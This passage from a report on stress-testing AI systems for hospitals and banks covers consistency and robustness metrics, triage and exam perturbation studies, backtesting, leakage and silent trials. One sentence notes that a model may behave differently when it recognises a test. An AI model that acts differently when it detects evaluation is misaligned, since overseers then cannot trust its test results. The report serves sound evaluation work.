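| 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 17% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 0% | 1 | 0% |

The last column assumes that the runs are independent. If an agent has a 90% chance of handling a certain refund correctly and eight customers ask for it, the chance that all eight get the right result is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. For a 95% chance of getting all eight right, the agent would need to succeed 99.4% of the time.

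An average pass rate can't reveal this problem. One agent might always pass the same nine of ten tasks and fail the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of passing each task. Both are 90% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.64. A bank could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second could fail any task.

The score also depends on the number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs, which can never split evenly, so a task with a true 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. A task with a true 80% chance averages 0.49 instead of 0.36. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of runs. Even many runs of one case provide little evidence about other cases.

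Older figures from this research are not usable. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results, the formula in the preprint was wrong. It gave a score of zero to every task that the agent passed on some runs and failed on others, so passing four runs in five counted the same as passing half of them.

### Robustness, predictability and safety

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Another is robustness, which is how well an agent keeps working when conditions change. They measure it by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. The changes include failures in the agent's tools, different data formats and reworded instructions.

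This ratio can hide many changes in individual results. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks with the original instructions and 80 with reworded ones. Its robustness score is 1, but if the two sets of 20 failures have no tasks in common, rewording changed the results of 40 tasks. Testers should also count how many individual results changed.

An agent is predictable if users can tell from its stated confidence when it is likely to fail. The Brier score measures this overall by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that is 90% confident adds 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The score depends on calibration and also on discrimination, which is how much more confident the agent is when it succeeds than when it fails. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) illustrates what happens without discrimination. The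 chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency, so a clinic that had a nurse review only the low-confidence answers would have caught none of those errors.

Safety, in this framework, covers how often an agent breaks rules such as protecting personal data, and how much harm results. The formula is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations),

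with a weight of 0.25 for a low-severity violation and 1 for a high-severity one. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of the overall average because a good average can conceal a rare disaster. Take an agent that scores 0.80 on each of the other dimensions and causes serious harm in 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score to about 0.85. They instead treat safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet regardless of its other scores.

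The safety score needs explaining even on its own. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, but few hospitals would consider the two agents equally safe.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. They ran each agent five times on every task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and then tested it with five rewordings of each task, altered data formats and tool failures injected with a probability of 20%.

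Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. The combined reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents still performed well when tools failed, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models had better-calibrated confidence, but it was not always a better guide to whether they had succeeded on a given task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Discouragingly for banks, the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

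It is debatable how bad the consistency results are. The paper describes outcome consistency as low, but the best agents on the tracker score between 0.81 and 0.87. An agent could score 0.84 by giving the same result in all five runs on three-quarters of the tasks and splitting four to one on the rest. That would be tolerable for an assistant whose work somebody checks, but alarming for a system that issues refunds unattended. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomous an agent is, the more reliable it should have to be.

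The newest models in the results are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so the findings don't cover the strongest models available in December 2026. The two benchmarks also cover only a small sample of what agents do, and neither involves medical decisions or lending.

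### Triage advice from ChatGPT Health

The most prominent stress test in medicine concerns triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) describes a January 2026 test of OpenAI's consumer health tool. The researchers logged the underlying model as gpt-5-mini thinking. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases by describing 30 situations both with and without objective findings such as test results. The researchers then made 16 versions of each case by varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the case included an "anchoring" remark that might bias the answer. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

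ChatGPT Health chose too low a level in 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies. This 52% figure drew wide attention, but the 64 answers covered only two situations. The level was too low in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In another 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never chose too low a level.

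In borderline cases, for which clinicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels, the anchoring remark raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. Changing the patient's race or sex had no statistically significant effect. In the clear urgent and emergency cases, 17.0% of the answers for Black patients were too low, compared with 14.3% for white patients. But the interval for the odds ratio ran from about 0.5 to 7.5, so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

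The most striking effect came from adding vital signs and laboratory results, which was not one of the 16 variations. In one case the patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 versions that gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 that also gave vital signs and laboratory results. Adding laboratory results to a message about suicide should not remove the crisis message. Testing only the first format would have suggested that the feature always worked, and testing only the second would have suggested that it never did.

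### How the format of a test changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues' instructions required a single letter as the answer and told the tool not to ask questions, unlike an ordinary conversation. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the 60 basic cases on six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the share of answers that were too low depended heavily on the format:

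| Patient's message | Form of answer | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text answer scored as not urgent enough recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two, usually the same day. Many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a symptom returned or a blood reading was high. The scoring had no category for such conditional advice. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on information that the model didn't have, and a test that stops after one message gives the patient no chance to supply it.

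Requiring a system to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. On a separately written asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 letter answers. Either format can affect the results, so the safest choice is to test with the format patients will use and have a clinician check how the answers are scored.

The replication weakens the 52% figure but doesn't remove the concern about asthma. When the case included test results showing low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, the newer models chose the emergency department in all 12 answers in the original format, but ChatGPT Health had done so in only 3 of 16. Ramaswamy and colleagues, citing asthma guidelines, read those results as a sign of impending respiratory failure. Without the test results, the newer models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 answers. A physician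 who audited the replication doubted that the asthma patient needed to go there at all, so some answers counted as errors may have been correct.

### Typing errors, tone and the patient's sex

A model's advice might change when the same message is run again, so a change after someone adds a typing error might not be caused by the error. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared every altered message with repeated runs of the original. It tested nine changes, including typing errors, extra spaces, capital letters, anxious or colourful language, and swapping or removing the patient's sex. It excluded conditions such as ovarian cancer, for which sex is relevant. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, all now old.

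Advice on whether patients could manage at home changed about 7 percentage points more often after an alteration than when the unaltered message was run again. If, for example, the advice changed in 10% of re-runs and 17% of messages with typing errors, a tester who skipped the re-runs would wrongly attribute the full 17% to typing errors. Colourful language had the largest effect, at about 13 points, and extra spaces alone added about 6. After alterations, models also told more patients who needed care to stay at home. Most alterations changed recommendations about visiting a clinician more for women than for men.

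The same group later compared models with doctors in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original messages (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient used colourful language.

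A rewrite can accidentally change the medical content as well as the tone. To reduce that risk, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same before and after the rewrite. On these cases, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of rewrite, Qwen 13.0 and DeepSeek 14.2. MedGemma lost only 1.3, although it started with the lowest accuracy. The filter is sensible for testing the models but less useful for comparing them with doctors, because it keeps only the cases where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same.

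The errors also differed in direction between the two studies. In the first, altered messages led models to recommend too little care. In the second, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and this tendency often increased after a rewrite. A hospital can't assume that a sensitive model will err on the side of caution, so it needs to count changes in each direction separately.

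### Exam questions with a missing answer or a different image

Other stress tests start from medical exam questions, which have agreed answers. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 68 multiple-choice questions, and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models were less accurate on the changed questions, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. The other three models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

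Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models partly match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. They may be right, but the new questions are also harder, because choosing "none" requires ruling out every treatment listed instead of just recognising the right one. Without scores from doctors on the same questions, it's hard to say how much of the drop comes from a fault peculiar to the models. The smaller drops for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length, suggest that the weakness was already shrinking in early 2025.

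*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 on questions with medical images. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it, when guessing would give 20%. It must have used something other than the image, perhaps the wording of the options or questions in its training data. GPT-4o had the lowest score without the images, 3.4%, because it often declined to answer, which is the best behaviour for a clinic.

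Shuffling the answer options had a smaller effect. After shuffling, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly when the images were left out and eight more when they were included. Gu and colleagues treat the fall as evidence of shortcuts and the rise as probably due to chance. The two changes are similar in size, so they need the same scrutiny. Running the unshuffled questions several times would have shown how large a rise or fall to expect from chance.

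In their most informative test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Even so, a model that repeats its old diagnosis when the scan changes has a more dangerous fault than one confused by a misspelling, and a test limited to changes that leave the correct answer the same would not detect it.

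### Repeatability in finance

Another reason banks want repeatable outputs is that an auditor may ask them to reproduce a decision months later. Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models 480 times in total on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing client messages with a required disclaimer, and turning plain-English questions into database queries. At temperature zero, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B, produced identical text in all 16 runs of each task. For the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate of identical outputs was only 12.5%. On the annual report questions, it was 75% for Llama-3.3-70B and 56% for Mistral Medium.

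Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, the maker of Granite, conclude that only the small models are fit for all regulated tasks, which goes further than the evidence. Their main measure counts a single different character as a failure, so two answers with the same figures in a different order don't match. Sixteen identical runs are also compatible with a mismatch rate of up to 17%, and a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. They mention a bank that must give identical applicants identical credit decisions as an illustration, but they did not test credit decisions.

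Repeatability can look much better when it is measured as a share of total variance. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a language model for three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts came from differences between responses, and only 4% from differences between runs. That is reassuring for research that averages thousands of forecasts, but it may not be for a single decision. If the forecasts have an overall standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 4% corresponds to a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, enough to move a borderline case across a bank's cut-off.

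Results can vary more when an agent carries out a whole analysis. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had models analyse each sample of simulated investment returns three times and decide whether the returns were predictable. On 20 samples with unpredictable returns, all three conclusions matched 80% of the time for the model labelled Opus, 85% for Sol, 70% for Terra and 45% for the older Qwen3-32B. Over all samples, including some with a weak predictable pattern, two runs by the same model disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. An investment firm that ran the analysis only once would not know that a second run might reverse the conclusion.

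The method for irrelevant applicant details is the same as for patient messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender runs 1,000 applications through its system, runs them again unchanged, and then runs them with only the applicants' first names changed from men's to women's:

| Compared with the first run | Approval became refusal | Refusal became approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged application | 15 | 14 |
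| Name changed | 40 | 15 |

The first row shows ordinary inconsistency, with decisions changing in both directions about equally often. In the second row, women lose 25 more approvals than they gain. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur only about once in 1,000 tests. The lender would have found unequal treatment without knowing which applicants would have repaid.

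The test should also remove information that the decision depends on. If the lender deletes the payslips from 200 complete applications, the system should request them. If it approves 30 of those applicants anyway, it is either leaving income out of its decision or making up a figure, and its accuracy on complete files would not reveal the fault.

### Consistently wrong

A consistent system can give the same wrong answer every time. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent solves 12.9% of the tasks but scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as the three agents with the best overall reliability, because it fails the same tasks every time. Similarly, when ChatGPT Health was given an asthma case without test results, it chose too low a level in 15 of 16 versions. A hospital that tested only for changes in the answer would have found the system consistent.

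Repeating a case and taking the majority answer can correct occasional mistakes but not steady ones. Suppose a hospital runs each case five times. If the system is right 80% of the time on a case and the runs are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If it is right only 20% of the time, the majority is right about 6% of the time, so voting makes the result worse while making it look more certain. However, testers who have the correct answers can find steady errors and avoid using the system on those cases.

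Consistency scores are useful only alongside accuracy. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. If the model had a 60.3% chance of passing each task, five runs would give a consistency of about 0.23. On most tasks, it must therefore either pass nearly every time or fail nearly every time. An airline could use that information to decide which requests to hand to its staff.

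### Choosing realistic changes

The best changes to test are those that will appear in the inputs the system receives in use. A hospital can look through old patient messages for common misspellings, missing details and the ways frightened people describe pain. A lender can look for scanned documents in the wrong order and incomes given by the week instead of the month. A random string of symbols might also break a model, but that failure matters less if such strings never appear in real loan files.

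An expert then has to check each altered case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 60 triage cases, and a physician found that eight rewrites had changed the urgency or the content, so the researchers replaced them. Changing a patient's sex needs particular care, since sex can be irrelevant to a sprained ankle but essential to assessing abdominal pain, which pregnancy can cause. When a change should alter the answer, experts should decide on the new correct answer before they see any outputs.

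Testers can't try every combination of details, because ten details with two settings each would produce 1,024 versions of one case. Changing one detail at a time makes the cause of a failure clear. Ramaswamy and colleagues used every combination of four details to make 16 versions, a design that can also show whether two details do more harm together. Testers should also remove giveaways such as the benchmark's name, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Princeton researchers found the benchmark's name in file paths visible to their agents on GAIA.

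The effort required depends mostly on how the answers are scored. Suppose a hospital tests 200 cases, each in six versions: the original, four with a harmless change and one with a new danger sign. Running each version five times produces 200 × 6 × 5, or 6,000 answers. A computer can generate these overnight and, if each answer is a single letter, count them immediately. If patients will see free text, clinicians have to read at least a sample of it, because two answers that earn the same letter may contain different advice, such as going to hospital tonight or waiting to see what happens.

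## Backtesting market models, and what happens when test data are reused

In a backtest, a bank compares each day's forecast of risk with the profit or loss that followed. This lets the bank test a model even though it can't rerun a trading day the way a tester can give a language model the same patient case twice. A backtest needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it works as well on an opaque model as on a simple one.

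### A loss that should be rare

Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on about 1 trading day in 100, or 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. Each such day counts as one exception, whether the bank loses $11 million or $200 million.

Regulators have used such counts since the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The Committee writes banking standards that national regulators adopt, often with changes. Its current rule, in *Internal models approach*, applies to banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses.

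For each of the past 250 trading days, the bank compares its VaR with its actual profit or loss and with the profit or loss it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions. It leaves fees out of both, since steady fee income could hide a faulty model. It then counts the exceptions for each and uses the larger number. A day with a missing figure also counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by leaving out a bad result.

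| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital if the model's figure is $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | $300 million |
| Amber (formerly yellow) | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | $340 to $384 million |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | $400 million |

The last column leaves out other charges. In the red zone, the supervisor may also ban the model. A single trading desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level.

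The model's figure in this calculation is now mostly expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which, unlike VaR, reflects the size of extreme losses. The backtest still uses VaR because counting exceptions is much easier than checking an average of rare losses.

### How often the zones mislead

If a model's true exception rate is *p* and the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

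[250! ÷ (*k*! × (250 − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ.

Adding up these chances, which the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* tabulates, shows how often models of different quality end the year in each zone:

| True exception rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
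| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years, while a model with twice the proper exception rate has four or fewer, and so stays green, in about 44% of years. Moving the cut-off makes one of these errors less common and the other more common, so the Committee has an amber zone between accepting a model and rejecting it. The amber penalties are meant to correct the model's loss estimate. Five exceptions in 250 days imply a 2% rate, and if returns follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 13% larger than the 98% loss. Raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 increases it by the same 13%.

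More data would make it easier to tell good models from bad ones. Over 1,000 trading days, a rule that rejected models with 15 or more exceptions would wrongly reject about 8% of correct models and wrongly accept about 10% of models with a 2% exception rate. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and a bank changes its positions and models much faster than that.

### Exceptions that come together

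Two banks might each have four exceptions in a year, one bank's a few months apart and the other's on four consecutive days. Both are in the green zone, but the second bank's model failed more dangerously. It probably reacted too slowly when the market became turbulent. If returns are normally distributed and their volatility doubles while VaR stays the same, the daily chance of an exception rises from 1% to about 12%, and the bank takes the losses before it can rebuild its capital.

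Two standard tests separate the number of exceptions from their timing. Paul Kupiec's test, from 1995, looks only at the number. With *x* exceptions in *T* days and an observed rate *r* = *x* ÷ *T*, it calculates

2 × [*x* ln(*r* ÷ *p*) + (*T* − *x*) ln((1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *p*))]

and rejects the model if the result is above 3.84, a limit meant to reject about 5% of correct models. For a 99% VaR over 250 days, one to six exceptions pass. Zero exceptions fail, because the model probably overstates risk, although a correct model has an 8% chance of a year without any. Basel's zones accept zero, since supervisors worry less about a bank holding too much capital.

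Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares the chance of an exception the day after another exception with the chance after a day without one. For the bank with four in a row, these chances are 3 in 4 and 1 in 245. A similar formula gives a score of 23.5 for this bank and 0.13 for the one with scattered exceptions, and the limit is again 3.84. The test misses clusters in which no exception directly follows another. Four exceptions on alternate days would also score 0.13, so analysts often add tests that account for exceptions more than one day back.

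Clustering is also a problem for the zones, because the binomial formula assumes that days are independent. Models can pass for years in calm markets and then fail together. *CP9/26* (2026), a consultation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, states that before the Committee revised its rules in 2009, capital for market risk was too small to absorb banks' losses.

The current Basel rule is not yet in force everywhere. The EU has deferred its version to 1 January 2027 (A&O Shearman, *EC seeks further views on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks*, 2026), and the UK has delayed the part on internal models until 2028 (Regulation Tomorrow, *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*, 2026). The US Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rules on 1 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and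 GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Many banks may avoid the test by using a standard formula for capital. LSEG's *Regulators reassessing the FRTB Internal Models Approach* cites an industry survey in which about ten banks expected to keep approved models under the original version of the new rules, compared with more than 80 under the old ones.

### The best of many backtests

A bank's risk model produces one VaR figure a day, which the bank can't revise later, but someone designing a trading strategy can try thousands of rules on the same price history and keep the best. The usual measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the interest on cash divided by the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that beats cash by an average of 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.

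A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over *Y* years varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √*Y*. If someone tries *N* unrelated strategies of this kind, the expected ratio of the best one is approximately

(1 ÷ √*Y*) × [0.423 × *z*(1 − 1 ÷ *N*) + 0.577 × *z*(1 − 1 ÷ (2.718 × *N*))],

where *z*(*q*) is the point below which a share *q* of a standard normal distribution lies. With five years of data and 100 strategies, this gives 0.447 × 2.53, or 1.13. At a standard deviation of 10%, the winner would seem to beat cash by more than 11% a year, and its expected advantage in the following year would be zero.

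David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado turned this into a correction in 2014. Their deflated Sharpe ratio measures how many standard errors the winner lies above the expected best of *N* unskilled strategies, and converts the answer into a score between 0 and 1. The full formula also allows for lopsided returns and for extreme ones, both of which make a Sharpe ratio less certain. Without those adjustments, a measured ratio of 1.5 over five years works out as follows:

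| Strategies tried | Expected best without skill | Deflated score of a 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

With a pass mark of 0.95, the same track record passes if it was the best of ten strategies tried but fails if it was the best of 100. The correction therefore depends on counting every attempt, including those the analyst quickly abandoned. Variations on one idea count for less than the same number of unrelated strategies, because their results are correlated.

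With Jonathan Borwein and Qiji Jim Zhu, the same two researchers also proposed a way to estimate the probability of backtest overfitting. An analyst cuts the historical data into, say, 16 blocks, picks eight, finds the strategy that did best on them, and checks how it ranked on the other eight. The analyst repeats this for all 12,870 ways to pick eight blocks. The estimated probability of overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner ranks in the bottom half on the other eight blocks. If no strategy has any skill, the estimate is about 50%.

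A low figure is reassuring about how the analyst chose the strategy, but it can't reveal an error that affects the whole history. If a strategy profits in every block because the data include information that wasn't yet available at the time of each trade, it will do well in both halves of every split.

### Trading agents that know what happened next

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a backtest uses information that did not exist at the time of the trade. Careless timestamps can cause it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline about good earnings and bets against it after one about bad earnings. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang instead used each headline's minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.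 The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the calendar-date version traded on at that day's closing price.

Backtests of language models can leak information about the test period even when the input data are correctly timestamped, because the models' training data may cover that period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

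Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, examined how such knowledge affects profits. They ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o over six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. The model's training data ended in October 2023, before the second period. The market rose by just over 13% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in 2024. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so the fall for any one agent could be chance, and the five results are not independent because all the agents used the same model and stocks. There is more direct evidence of the cause in another of their tests, where the agents left 69% to 82% of their predictions unchanged when important inputs such as prices and earnings reports were altered or removed.

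*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews research in which telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events did not help, but using models trained only on earlier text did. Another approach is to hide company names and dates. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system that uses similar disguises, though its designers do not claim that the disguises remove the bias. Testing only on data from after a model's training cutoff is safer, but the cutoff a vendor states can be too late or too early. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that a model's knowledge can end months before its stated cutoff, and *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites models that gave specific facts about events after their stated cutoffs.

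### Longer tests and live markets

The agents do worse in fairer tests. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that most agents in the StockBench benchmark did no better than buying and holding the stocks when tested on prices from March to July 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. When the FinSABER benchmark extended testing to two decades and more than 100 stocks, the advantages reported in earlier papers shrank considerably. The models' training data covered most of those years, so memory should, if anything, have made the results look better.

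Wang's study is the most careful of these tests. Six small and mid-sized models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta traded 56 large US stocks in 91 runs, covering the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rise of 2026. Wang measured how much of each return came from holding the market or common styles such as growth stocks. The remainder, called alpha, would reflect skill in choosing stocks.

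No run had a statistically significant alpha, but this alone is weak evidence against skill, because a single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which suggests that these models had little if any skill on average. The agents also did about as well with no headlines, or with headlines about the wrong company, as with the right ones. In the 2020 crash they sold as prices fell, going from 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak to 14% at the bottom.

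Wang emphasises that a simple trend-following rule beat every agent in 2020 and 2026. But the rule was the best of five that Wang tried, which biases the comparison in its favour, and it lost money in 2022. The stock list also inflates every 2020 result, because it consists of companies that are large today. Holding all 56 stocks in equal amounts would have earned 40.1% that year, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

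Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A ranking based on one run per model therefore mostly reflects chance. The agents were much better at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, the share it held in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 points. A bank might reasonably rely on such an agent to carry out an existing rule, but not to come up with its own.

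Live trading removes the leaks because models can't have been trained on future prices, but it is slow. Wang mentions one live benchmark, LiveTradeBench, that ran for 50 days. In that time, the best of ten agents with no skill would be expected to show an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 by chance.

### Tuning and memorising in medicine

Medical developers can mistake chance for improvement in the same way. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a mammogram system on one test set with 246 cancers, and every version truly finds 80% of them. Each measured sensitivity has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best will score about 86%, and the team will report a six-point improvement that is due only to chance. Real versions of one system make many of the same mistakes, so the false gain would usually be smaller, but the team can't tell how much smaller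 from the same test set.

Reusing test data does more harm when the test set is small. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs to match ImageNet, a test set that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition systems. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the systems ranked in nearly the same order, which suggests that the new photographs were harder and that reuse had done little damage. ImageNet's test set had 50,000 images, enough to limit the chance gain from 100 attempts to about half a percentage point, but medical test sets with a few hundred true cases are too small to limit it that much.

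Medical exam questions raise the same problem as old share prices. Many are on the internet, often with their answers, so a model may have met them in training. If it remembers a share *c* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right, its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*.

A model that has memorised 30% of an exam and can answer 70% of new questions scores 79%. Testers can check for memorisation by comparing the model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cutoff, provided that doctors find the two sets equally hard. Rewording the old questions is easier but less reliable, because the model may still give the memorised answer.

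### Protecting the test data, and the price

The surest protection is a test set that an independent body holds and the developer never sees. However, the developer then learns little about why a model failed, and somebody has to pay the custodian. Keeping the test set secret is also difficult when a model runs only on its vendor's servers, because every test sends the vendor the questions. A hospital then needs either a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping the questions or a new set for each test.

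A custodian can limit how often developers try and how much they learn from each attempt. Suppose a hospital wants to rule out a failure rate of 1% and will accept a 5% chance of passing a bad system. With one attempt allowed, the system must complete 299 tests without a failure. If the developer may submit up to 20 versions, the custodian can allow each a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, which raises the requirement to 597 tests without a failure. Twenty attempts therefore require about twice as many cases as one, provided the custodian reports only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. If the developer saw exact scores or a list of the failures, they could tune the next version to those particular cases.

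Registering an analysis means writing down the model version, the measure, the pass mark and the number of attempts before anyone sees the results. It costs little money, but it limits analysts, who must leave an unexpected finding in one subgroup for the next study to test. Trading firms also dislike putting their ideas on record. Registration is weakest for tests on old data, because an analyst can look at the data first and register afterwards, and because nobody can register what a language model has already been trained on.

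Fresh cases avoid most of these problems, but collecting them takes more time and work than any other remedy. Finding another 246 cancers means screening another 41,000 women and waiting for the diagnoses. A large screening programme can do this within a year, and several hospitals can share the work. New market data accumulate only one day at a time, however many firms collect them. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of new data before its average excess return is likely to be two standard errors above zero, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years.

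## Running the system silently, then handing over decisions in stages

A hospital or bank gets new cases every day, and nobody can have tuned a system on them beforehand. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system runs on these live cases, but nobody acts on its outputs. If it does well, the organisation can start handing over decisions a few at a time, with people checking them.

### How a silent trial works

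The team freezes one version of the system and connects it to the live data it would use in service. The system scores each case as it arrives and logs the score and the time, but the staff responsible for the case don't see the score. Weeks or months later, the team compares the logged scores with the actual outcomes, such as biopsy results. This rules out the look-ahead leakage that spoils many backtests, because every score is recorded before anyone knows the outcome.

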